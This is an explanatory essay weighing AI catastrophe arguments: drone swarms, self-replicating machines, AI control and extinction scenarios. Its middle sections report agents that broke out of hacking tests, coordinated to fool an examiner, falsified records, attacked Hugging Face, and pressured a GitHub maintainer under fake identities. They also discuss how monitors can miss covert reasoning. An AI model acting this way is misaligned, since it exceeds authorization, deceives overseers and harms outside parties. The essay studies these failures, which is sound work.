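If output instead doubled every year, the factories would have built 5 million × (2^*t* − 1) drones after *t* years, and the total would pass eight billion during the eleventh year. They would make about 5.1 billion drones that year, roughly four times the number of smartphones people buy annually.

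Real drones crash, miss their targets and get lost, but one carrying a chemical weapon might kill many people at once. The table leaves out births and shows how much the number of drones per death matters.

| Assumption | Drones needed | Constant output | Output doubling yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each drone kills 100 people | 80 million | 16 years | 4.1 years |
| Each drone kills one person | 8 billion | 1,600 years | 10.6 years |
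| Ten drones for each death | 80 billion | 16,000 years | 14.0 years |
| A hundred drones for each death | 800 billion | 160,000 years | 17.3 years |

If nine out of ten drones fail, a country with constant output needs another 14,400 years, but one that doubles its output every year needs only about three more. When output doubles every year, production growth matters much more than the quality of each drone. The top row is an exception, since 16 years of constant output would be enough. That estimate assumes 80 million such warheads, though, and victims who stay crowded together through years of attacks.

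Limited range makes the task harder. A drone that can fly 20 km from its launch point can reach about 1,260 square kilometres, so covering all of Earth's land would take at least 119,000 launch points. Most land is nearly empty, but an attacker trying to kill everyone would also have to reach people in remote places, and the last survivors would be the hardest to find. Larger drones fly further, but they cost more and would slow the doubling.

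Someone also has to mine the metals, make the chips and explosives, generate the power, and transport the finished drones. Today people do most of that work. A swarm that killed indiscriminately would soon kill the people who supply it, and production would collapse long before the eleventh year unless machines could run the whole supply chain.

The victims would also have years to respond. They could bomb the factories, jam the signals between drones, hang nets over streets or build drones of their own. Attackers can adapt by adding armour or longer-range weapons. The Pentagon treats defence as urgent, and in September 2026 Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

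Whether robot swarms could threaten humanity depends on who controls mass production. Anyone who could double drone output for a decade without opposition would already control much of the world's industry. If an AI system were in that position, people would have lost control before the drones attacked. Swarms could help such a system complete its takeover, but something else would have caused the original loss of control.

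### Machines that copy themselves

A swarm might escape these limits if its machines could copy themselves. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic machines that do this using the material around them. If each copy takes 1,000 seconds to build, one machine becomes more than 68 billion in ten hours, after 36 doublings. Within two days the copies would outweigh the Earth. This scenario became known as "grey goo", and it's the one case in which a swarm might end human life without anyone first taking over the world's factories.

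Like the simplest drone calculation, this one leaves out energy and raw materials. Some bacteria double nearly as fast, but they run out of food and other organisms eat them. Amodei worries about "mirror" bacteria, which scientists might build from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses. Existing organisms might be unable to digest them, which would remove one of the usual checks on their growth. Mirror bacteria would be living things rather than robots, but they are closer to something people might build. According to a 2024 scientific report, they could plausibly be created within one to a few decades.

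Drexler later played down the risk of grey goo. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that tiny machines in a fixed factory could make things quickly and cheaply without moving about, feeding on natural materials or copying themselves. Engineers would therefore have no need to build anything like grey goo, which would also be very hard to make. Drexler and Phoenix still thought it possible and wanted governments to prohibit it, but they worried more that countries would use such factories to make weapons, a danger that depends on who controls production.

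An ordinary robot factory that could build more robot factories would raise the same problem more slowly. It would still need mines, power and transport. If machines ran those too, the factories could keep doubling in number without human workers, but nobody has built a supply chain like that.

### Massacre

A swarm could cause a catastrophe without coming close to wiping out humanity. Even if it took ten drones to kill one person, one year's output of five million drones could kill 500,000 people. A much smaller number could attack a stadium or a market, where people have few defences.

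Armed groups already use drones. Kallenborn reports that Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in one month during the battle of Mosul. In January 2018, attackers sent 13 bomb-carrying drones made of plywood and tape against two Russian bases in Syria. Russia said it had stopped them all, but the group that claimed responsibility said the attack had destroyed a missile launcher. Kallenborn found no independent evidence for the group's claim.

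None of these attacks used a true swarm. In 2020 Kallenborn could find no commercial software that let drones coordinate, and he thought coordination would be particularly difficult for armed groups. It is probably becoming easier, since the Russia-based developers in Anthropic's September 2026 report used Claude to write such software.

### Rule without loyal soldiers

A ruler who wants to crush a protest needs soldiers who will fire on it, and rulers have lost power when soldiers refused. Drones would remove that check. In March 2026 Amodei warned that a single leader might one day command ten million of them, Business Today (2026) reports. His main fear about such weapons is that they put too few "fingers on the button". (By then Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon, partly because the company thinks the technology isn't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.)

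A drone army would still need technicians, programmers and factory workers, and some of them might refuse to help. But a government can watch and pay a few thousand specialists more easily than several hundred thousand soldiers, and the specialists may never see the people their work kills. Amodei suggests giving branches of government other than the executive some oversight of these weapons.

Robot swarms could most plausibly become an existential threat by helping one regime take control of the whole world. If nobody could ever remove that regime, the loss would be permanent even if most people survived. The regime would first have to overcome rivals with swarms and nuclear weapons of their own. Amodei isn't sure nuclear weapons would deter it, because very capable AI might find an opponent's missile submarines or disable its warning satellites. Even a stalemate between several such powers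 could leave each one free to repress its own people.

### Accidental escalation

Two countries might also end up in a war that neither wanted. Suppose their autonomous fleets are patrolling the same strait when one drone mistakes a fishing boat's radar for an attack and fires. The other fleet fires back within seconds, and by the time the commanders understand what happened, dozens of ships are burning. In its new doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and shooting at it, which would leave people less time to catch a mistake. Each side can program its own drones to stop and wait for orders, but it can't be sure the other side has done the same.

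Robot swarms would be most dangerous near nuclear forces. A government that believed underwater drones had found its missile submarines might launch the missiles before it lost them. Nuclear weapons would cause most of the deaths, and humanity's survival would depend on how large the nuclear war became and whether enough people could still grow food afterwards.

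## What AI agents did without being told to

People who think AI itself is the threat worry about misalignment rather than malfunctions, such as a drone attacking the wrong boat. They disagree with the other side about whether misalignment has already begun. Much of the early evidence came from staged experiments, such as the blackmail scenes Amodei describes. The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 had a real victim, and later that month an agent in a British government test tried to trick a stranger into accepting malicious code.

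### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI tests how well its models can hack, partly to decide what safeguards they need before release. In one of these tests, ExploitGym, an agent receives a piece of software and information about a flaw in it. The agent has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data, known as a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone on an isolated computer without internet access.

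OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents in an internal service they shared. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet. By 4 July the agents were using the service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, wiping the messages, and the company restarted its hacking tests.

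METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help where others could see it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests had joined in and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

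The agents were trying to get a passing score. Many had tasks that were impossible as written, because the flaw they had to use did not lead to the flag. They soon worked out the flags another way. But they had read the research paper about the test, and believed that an automated examiner would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated. So hundreds of them worked together to find ways to fool the examiner. One agent handed out about a tenth of all the assignments. The agents were interested in Hugging Face mainly because it might hold records of earlier attempts, which might show how the examiner worked.

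OpenAI's version of the test had no examiner and checked only the flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had. The agents gained nothing by attacking another company for several days.

The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took a limited amount of private data. Many of them stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. Other agents then targeted OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI began shutting the tests down only on 19 July, after a security alert. The next day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents, four days after Hugging Face had made the intrusion public.

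### How far to trust the reconstruction

Two people from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research carried out the independent investigation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and looked almost entirely at the week from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not include the first messages in May or the later takeover of OpenAI's cluster.

Because there were about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, most of them extremely long, an AI model did most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free. The model was GPT-5.6 Sol, copies of which had joined the attack. METR caught it making errors and accepting the attackers' view of events too readily. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had deliberately given malicious code a harmless-looking description. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but is not confident it would have noticed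 a lie.

OpenAI set the dates, could remove confidential information, and allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. A bigger limitation was that the investigators could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, so they couldn't test what would make it attack again. Their remit also did not include how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation would need access to the models, the staff and the training data.

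The main events are not in doubt, since Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and OpenAI admits to it. METR's figures on the agents' reasoning are much less certain, because an AI model sorted the evidence and people checked only some of its work.

### An aim that OpenAI did not intend

METR, Amodei and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, all treat the attack as a case of misalignment. CNAS says in *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) that the attack shows advanced AI systems can do harm "against their operators’ intent".

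Some agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorized. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, but continued, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was a legitimate part of its task. A search of all the records found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

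It is less obvious that the agents had a goal of their own, since OpenAI had told them to pass a test and they tried to pass it. But OpenAI wanted to find out whether its models could exploit particular flaws, while the agents were trying to get the examiner to pass them. An observer can't tell these aims apart when the task is solvable, but an agent with OpenAI's aim would report that an impossible task was broken. These agents looked for a way to cheat instead.

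Training had probably encouraged this behavior. OpenAI found that in one training run, an agent told to recreate a piece of software had instead broken into the original, copied it and received a high reward. Elaborate cheating of this kind became more common during a run that contributed to the research model. The training process reinforced the cheating even though nobody at OpenAI wanted a model that cheats, which is close to the way Carlsmith expects misalignment to arise.

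METR had AI sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the examiner or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
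| Follow another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the software it had to break into | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The third row matches what instrumental convergence would predict. Two-thirds of these agents wanted access that would be useful for almost anything, and some stopped thinking about their own tasks altogether. There is less evidence of self-preservation. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own tests, and at least one went ahead after another agent asked it to accept "permadeath". This is still consistent with the theory, because many of the volunteers believed the examiner would fail them anyway.

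Misalignment does not easily explain the agents' inconsistency. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in, but some declined, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical. We won't." When another asked the group whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, an agent that was probably taking part in the hacking vetoed the idea as manipulation of a real person. One agent had qualms about running unauthorised code but dropped them when a fellow test subject, which had no authority to approve a break-in, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

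The agents look more like Amodei's description of AI models than like a machine with one fixed goal. They seem to have a mix of humanlike traits, including some scruples, and poor judgment about whose instructions count.

METR saw only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to hide from humans, although they worked hard to mislead the examiner they imagined and to get past automated security checks. About 7% of the records METR studied contain entries that an agent had falsified, but those it found were small, obvious tests. METR admits that it could have missed better-hidden cases.

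### A company that wasn't watching

Some security practitioners put most of the blame on OpenAI for building a dangerous test and guarding it badly. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, written before METR's report, Dubach argues that "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI" and distinguishes what the models did from what the surrounding system allowed.

OpenAI says it had software that reads an agent's reasoning and raises an alarm, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The tests also ran without the instructions and controls that surround ChatGPT. When OpenAI later restored them, it found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100.

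The test itself made things worse because its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. In late May, six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with the July outage and had to decide whether to restart the tests did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating.

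Negligence explains why the agents could get out and why nobody stopped them for so long, but not why they attacked Hugging Face. A spreadsheet program left unsupervised for two months would not have attacked anyone. OpenAI concluded that its alignment had failed as much as its security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. One could suspect the company of preferring that conclusion, since an unpredictable model sounds less blameworthy than an unsupervised one, but it also published most of the evidence against itself.

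The two explanations are compatible, and Kapoor and Narayanan hold a version of both. Leaving an agent unwatched is careless only if it might do something harmful, so anyone who accuses OpenAI of negligence accepts that its models might.

### Peers, altruism and sacrifice

The agents' reasoning often sounds excited and personal. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, and others wrote about peers, altruism and sacrifice. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the columnist Parmy Olson argue that humanlike language misleads people about such systems. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees.

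The agents' language is weak evidence of feelings, because AI models learn from text that people wrote and would produce such phrases whether or not anything inside them resembled excitement or loyalty. The "sacrifices" can also be explained without loyalty, since an agent that expected to fail anyway lost little by risking its test. One agent reasoned that its own "utility" was perhaps already near zero. OpenAI trains some of its models to share work with other agents, and believes that the habit spread to situations where nobody wanted it.

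METR found that agents usually shared their discoveries with no clear benefit to their own tasks. But only 21 of the 100 agents in the table gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack, far fewer than the most quotable passages suggest.

Software that OpenAI had told to work alone exchanged tens of thousands of messages, entered Hugging Face's servers and falsified some of its own records. Even described without humanlike words, this was an attack, and Hugging Face would have had to lock the software out whether or not it felt anything.

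The agents' written reasoning is also useful evidence because it often matched what they did next, which is why OpenAI now uses software to monitor it. The agent that wrote about vetoing the email posted a veto, and the one that had asked for permission apparently obeyed. People who object to the language are right that these passages don't reveal an inner life.

### A test with the internet switched on

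The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident later in July. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to see what a capable attacker could do, so they did not need to escape. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which an agent, powered by one of seven models, had to break into a simulated company network. In ten runs, the agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions, however, were part of one long effort by one agent.

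That agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, one of its fake accounts posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. When another user publicly called the code malicious, the agent denied it, swapped in a new malicious version and claimed to have fixed an accident. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

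AISI blames itself for part of this. In some runs, a setup mistake led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. The agents also had no instructions to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so a flawed test can't be the whole explanation.

More charitably, the agent may have thought everyone it met was part of the exercise. At one point it wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real." But it then seems to have decided that the developers were part of the test anyway.

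AISI and Anthropic examined this possibility by replaying the incident. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October, AISI reported that telling Mythos 5 its target was a real person unrelated to the test did not make it attack less often. When the researchers separately asked it whether going ahead would do harm, it often answered yes. Kumari adds in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model frequently treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning to justify attacking them.

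These results make an honest mistake less likely but do not rule it out, because a model that suspects it is being tested may also suspect that "this is a real person" is part of the test. Even so, an agent that resolves its doubts in favor of continuing is dangerous on the internet.

Anthropic's own replays, which Kumari also reports, started from a particular point in the original run, after it had already gone wrong. Mythos 5 went on to launch the attack in 83% of them, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Because of that starting point, the 83% does not measure how likely Mythos 5 is to attack somebody when it starts a new task. The comparison between models is more informative, since it shows that the same situation does not lead every model to attack. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so they may have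 better values or may be better at recognising a test.

### Forty-four other cases

The two incidents involved hacking tests with safeguards removed, so they are weak evidence about ordinary use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, collected 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions, excluding tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR believes most of those from public documents happened during real use.

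In 25 of the 44 cases, the agent exceeded its task and tried to conceal what it had done. In five, the concealment could have fooled a user who looked closely. None of the agents disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from their records, so routine checks could have caught every case. In July, OpenAI's agents went somewhat further and learned to falsify new entries in their records, but METR saw no sign that they erased old ones.

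The list cannot show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many tasks they completed without trouble. Anthropic's publications supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more about its models' faults than its competitors do. METR warns that companies may have missed or kept quiet about much worse incidents.

Other searches found less. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), published in April before these incidents, reported no confirmed case of research sabotage by any of four leading models. Anthropic looked for incidents like OpenAI's by having Claude review 9.2 million of its own records that showed possible signs of internet access. The review found four, all from hacking tests by the same outside partner. The partner had told Claude it was in a simulation, but a mistake left it connected to the real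 internet. Anthropic faulted the model for reckless and biased reasoning despite the misleading setup. The review found nothing else as severe, though it too relied on an AI model to read the records.

Four cases among millions of records and nine among 43 runs are very different rates, but both may be accurate. Serious overreach seems to be rare in general and much more common when a persistent model has a hard hacking task and nobody is watching. Even a low rate matters when a company runs so many agents. The 1,200 agents that found one another at OpenAI were a small minority of those in the tests, but 700 of them broke into Hugging Face.

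## Whether control can keep pace with capability

OpenAI already had monitoring software that would probably have caught the agents before they broke into Hugging Face, but it wasn't running on those tests. It is reassuring that methods of control exist, but worrying that a leading company failed to use them. People who see AI as a tool and people who see it as an existential threat disagree about whether such methods will still work on much more capable agents.

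### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

In their essay of 14 September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan try to reconcile two reactions to the year's incidents. Security practitioners mostly blamed careless companies, while AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment and expect worse once agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners that known precautions would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't think companies can secure AI agents just by applying 30-year-old methods, and they say controlling more capable agents is an unsolved problem.

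They use "control" to mean security for AI agents, such as limits on what an agent can reach and software that monitors it. They argue that alignment alone won't prevent such incidents. Better training can make misbehaviour rarer, but a company that runs millions of agents can't count on every one behaving well. They think extra money would do more good in control than in alignment, and want it spent on researching how to control more capable agents, turning existing research into usable tools, and changing companies so that staff use those tools. They also want the law to make AI companies liable for what their agents do. With enough investment, they are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep up.

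This position is more demanding than the one they held in 2025, when their Knight First Amendment Institute essay argued that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They now admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a model is still being developed and tested. They also underplayed "jaggedness", AI systems' tendency to be far better at some tasks than others, and so underestimated how quickly hacking ability could improve. They still reject the idea that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, and would rather build defences against specific dangers, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI.

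The forecasting group AI Futures Project disputed the earlier essay in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, arguing that control without alignment is not enough and that AI progress has no strict speed limits. The two objections are connected because controls that work on this year's agents may fail on next year's, and the faster agents improve, the less time people have to replace those controls.

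AISI has shown that an organisation can add precautions fairly quickly. After its agents targeted real people in July, it paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October, about two months after the incident, it could resume most testing. But AISI is a public body that was willing to stop work, and a company racing its competitors may find stopping harder.

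### How fast hacking ability is growing

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then spent five months building a much harder network called Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it.

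Each agent started with a connection to the network but no passwords. It had to obtain a stored form of the password for the main administrator account in the company's research division. AISI gave it no hints and had not planted a way in.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
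| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. AISI had been raising its forecasts of hacking ability all year, but progress still exceeded them, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' protections for stored passwords, and the computers lacked recent security updates. The network had automated defences but nobody to notice an attack and stop it. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helped AISI review the network's design, said the results don't show that a model could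 evade a capable security team. The results therefore leave much of Kapoor and Narayanan's case intact. But Haigh also thinks many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

AISI also misconfigured a router, which let the agents fake connections from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking in from outside. The mistake was in the target network, not in the barriers around the test, which included running it offline and monitoring it separately. But people build those barriers too and could make similar mistakes. AISI had worked on the network for five months with help from a security company and still left a flaw that the agents could exploit.

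Haigh argues that the tools to stop such attacks already exist and that only the urgency is new. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his advice, which includes dealing with flaws within hours rather than days and disconnecting old systems that nobody can monitor. This poses a problem for the normal technology view, which holds that organisations take years to change how they work. If that is right, many will also be slow to defend themselves.

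### AI that does AI research

Recursive self-improvement could leave developers less and less time to check each new model before it helps build the next one, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*.

METR's November estimate, based on 11 weeks with internal data, was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of AI, but considers that figure very uncertain. People still direct the research, mostly using the models as assistants.

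METR's estimate comes mainly from tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Outsiders also cannot verify much of it, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removal makes the work harder to check but said that full publication would give other companies a "roadmap" for going faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his statement in full.

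Anthropic's published risk assessments have also lagged behind its progress. In May, METR found that the company had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR later found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates" the acceleration. Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI lets it make two years' progress in one, a point it said in August it had not reached. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it now has. This is some of the best evidence that capability is growing faster than understanding, because it comes from one of the companies that study the problem most closely.

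Whether the acceleration continues depends partly on how good AI becomes at deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this on eight AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same separate agent wrote the code in every run. The study compared each model with the best attempt by human experts on the same problem. If the expert needs 20 hours of graphics chip time to reach a score and the model needs 10, the model is twice as efficient.

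Claude Opus 5.5, the best model, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Its average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of leading models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that this may overstate how well models would do at a leading company's research. TasteVal's problems come with a clear score and quick feedback, and a model can do well on them by adapting known methods. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. They also labelled 540 of the models' final solutions for originality and found none with a component that was new to the research literature.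 The human experts' solutions had none either, so TasteVal's problems may not require invention.

TasteVal's trend in final scores is also much slower. If we ignore how much computing power models used, their scores relative to the expert's have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models are quickly learning to reach a good answer with less computing power, but are improving more slowly at finding a better answer. Using less computing power per answer still helps a company with a limited supply, because it can run more research on the same chips.

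AI agents have done worse in tests of open-ended research. In one, agents received six days, $3,000 and the central question of an unpublished research paper. They handled the engineering, but the original researchers reviewed the two resulting papers and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents had trouble recognizing when an approach had failed. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with what human researchers went on to publish. It found that agents were fairly good at identifying promising directions but worse at turning them into specific methods.

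Safety research may be harder to automate than work on capabilities. In August, Anthropic published a test in which models chose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with about 77% for other human researchers. With only 92 pairs of proposals, 60% is barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. If AI speeds up capabilities work more than safety research, control will fall behind.

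Faster research need not become an explosion. The futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself (Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*). For example, if each improvement led to a new one only a fifth as large, the gains would level off at a total of 1.25 times the first. The process sustains itself only if each improvement leads to another at least as large.

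Naam published this in September, before METR's report, and says he could be wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn show how much such estimates depend on recent data. When they put TasteVal's trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the probability that better research judgment alone would set off a self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation, since it assumes that progress on their small problems carries over to research at the leading companies. Control could also fail without such an acceleration, because even steady progress at twice the old speed halves the time to prepare for each new level of capability.

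### What a low cheating rate means

People need less control over agents that rarely misbehave. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for scores that models obtained by breaking the task's rules, and it flagged none of the final solutions from four leading models. The auditor ran on Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models it was checking. People confirmed whatever it flagged, which would not reveal cheating it missed. In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 designed and ran its own experiments without a monitor, and 1 of its 48 runs ended with a solution that broke the rules.

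These results suggest that capability doesn't inevitably lead to cheating, which is encouraging for Kapoor and Narayanan. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute the results partly to how they wrote the instructions and restricted the models' options. But a carefully designed test doesn't show how often models cheat in ordinary use.

Even a low rate of cheating adds up when a company runs many agents. An agent that cheated in 0.8% of its runs would produce 8,000 cases in a million. If each run were independent, a user would have an even chance of encountering at least one case within 87 runs. A monitor would help, but it would also make mistakes. Suppose it caught 99% of the 8,000 cases and wrongly flagged 1% of the honest runs. It would miss 80 cases and raise 17,840 alarms, more than half of them false. If staff began to ignore the alarms, the monitor would be of little use.

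Runs are not always independent, either. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together, and an average rate can't show how likely such a joint attack is. It also counts every case equally, although one case of cheating by a model that can break into a well-defended network could do far more damage than thousands by a weaker model.

A measured rate could also fall because models get better at hiding what they do, which is why AI safety researchers worry about covert reasoning. A model that left its shortcuts out of its written reasoning would look better behaved to a monitor that reads only the reasoning, even if it took as many shortcuts as before.

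### Which trends would support each side

Kapoor and Narayanan's view would gain support if cheating rates fell faster than the number of agents grew. A company that halves the rate while running ten times as many agents will still have five times as many cases. Evaluators would also need to check agents' actions against their written reasoning to confirm that the fall is real.

The opposing view would gain most if the slower trends in AI research sped up. If final scores on tests like TasteVal began to double every few months, or agents began to invent methods as good as the best human ones, developers would have much less reason to expect time to prepare. AI hacking ability already supports this view, because it has repeatedly exceeded the forecasts of the people who measure it.

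The time it takes to install precautions matters as much as their quality. AISI needed about two months to make its tests safe enough to resume, and on TasteVal's recent trend, leading models become almost 60% more efficient at research in that time. The two numbers measure different things, but they show why fixing precautions after each incident may not be enough. OpenAI and AISI both tightened their tests only after agents had attacked outsiders. Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism would be more convincing if companies installed controls before building the models that need them.

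## Whether loss of control could end in extinction

If those controls failed and nobody could stop a very capable AI system, people would be in serious danger but not yet dead or permanently subjugated. Carlsmith and the superforecasters who reviewed his argument disagreed most about whether an escaped AI system could kill or permanently subjugate eight billion people spread over most of the world's land.

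### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND report published in May 2025, examines whether an AI system could cause human extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate heating of the planet. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

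The team thinks nuclear weapons would leave survivors even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads. There are too few to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the usable farmland. Exploding them over the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. That comparison is weak evidence that people would survive, since the meteor killed about three-quarters of all species, but people can store food and move.

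The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes RAND's report on how AI might bring about a nuclear launch. A government could give AI a role in the decision. AI could also deceive the people in charge with propaganda or faked sensor data, or break into the control systems. RAND's team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction, although Vermeer says the war would be cataclysmic.

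Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks the species could eventually recover from a few thousand. To leave only 4,000 survivors out of eight billion, an attack would have to kill 99.99995% of people, including those the disease never reached. The team thinks somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens that kills nearly everyone it infects, and that AI could spread it around the world quickly. But some communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI system would have to find and kill them some other way. The team could not say whether such an attack is likely to work and did not rule it out.

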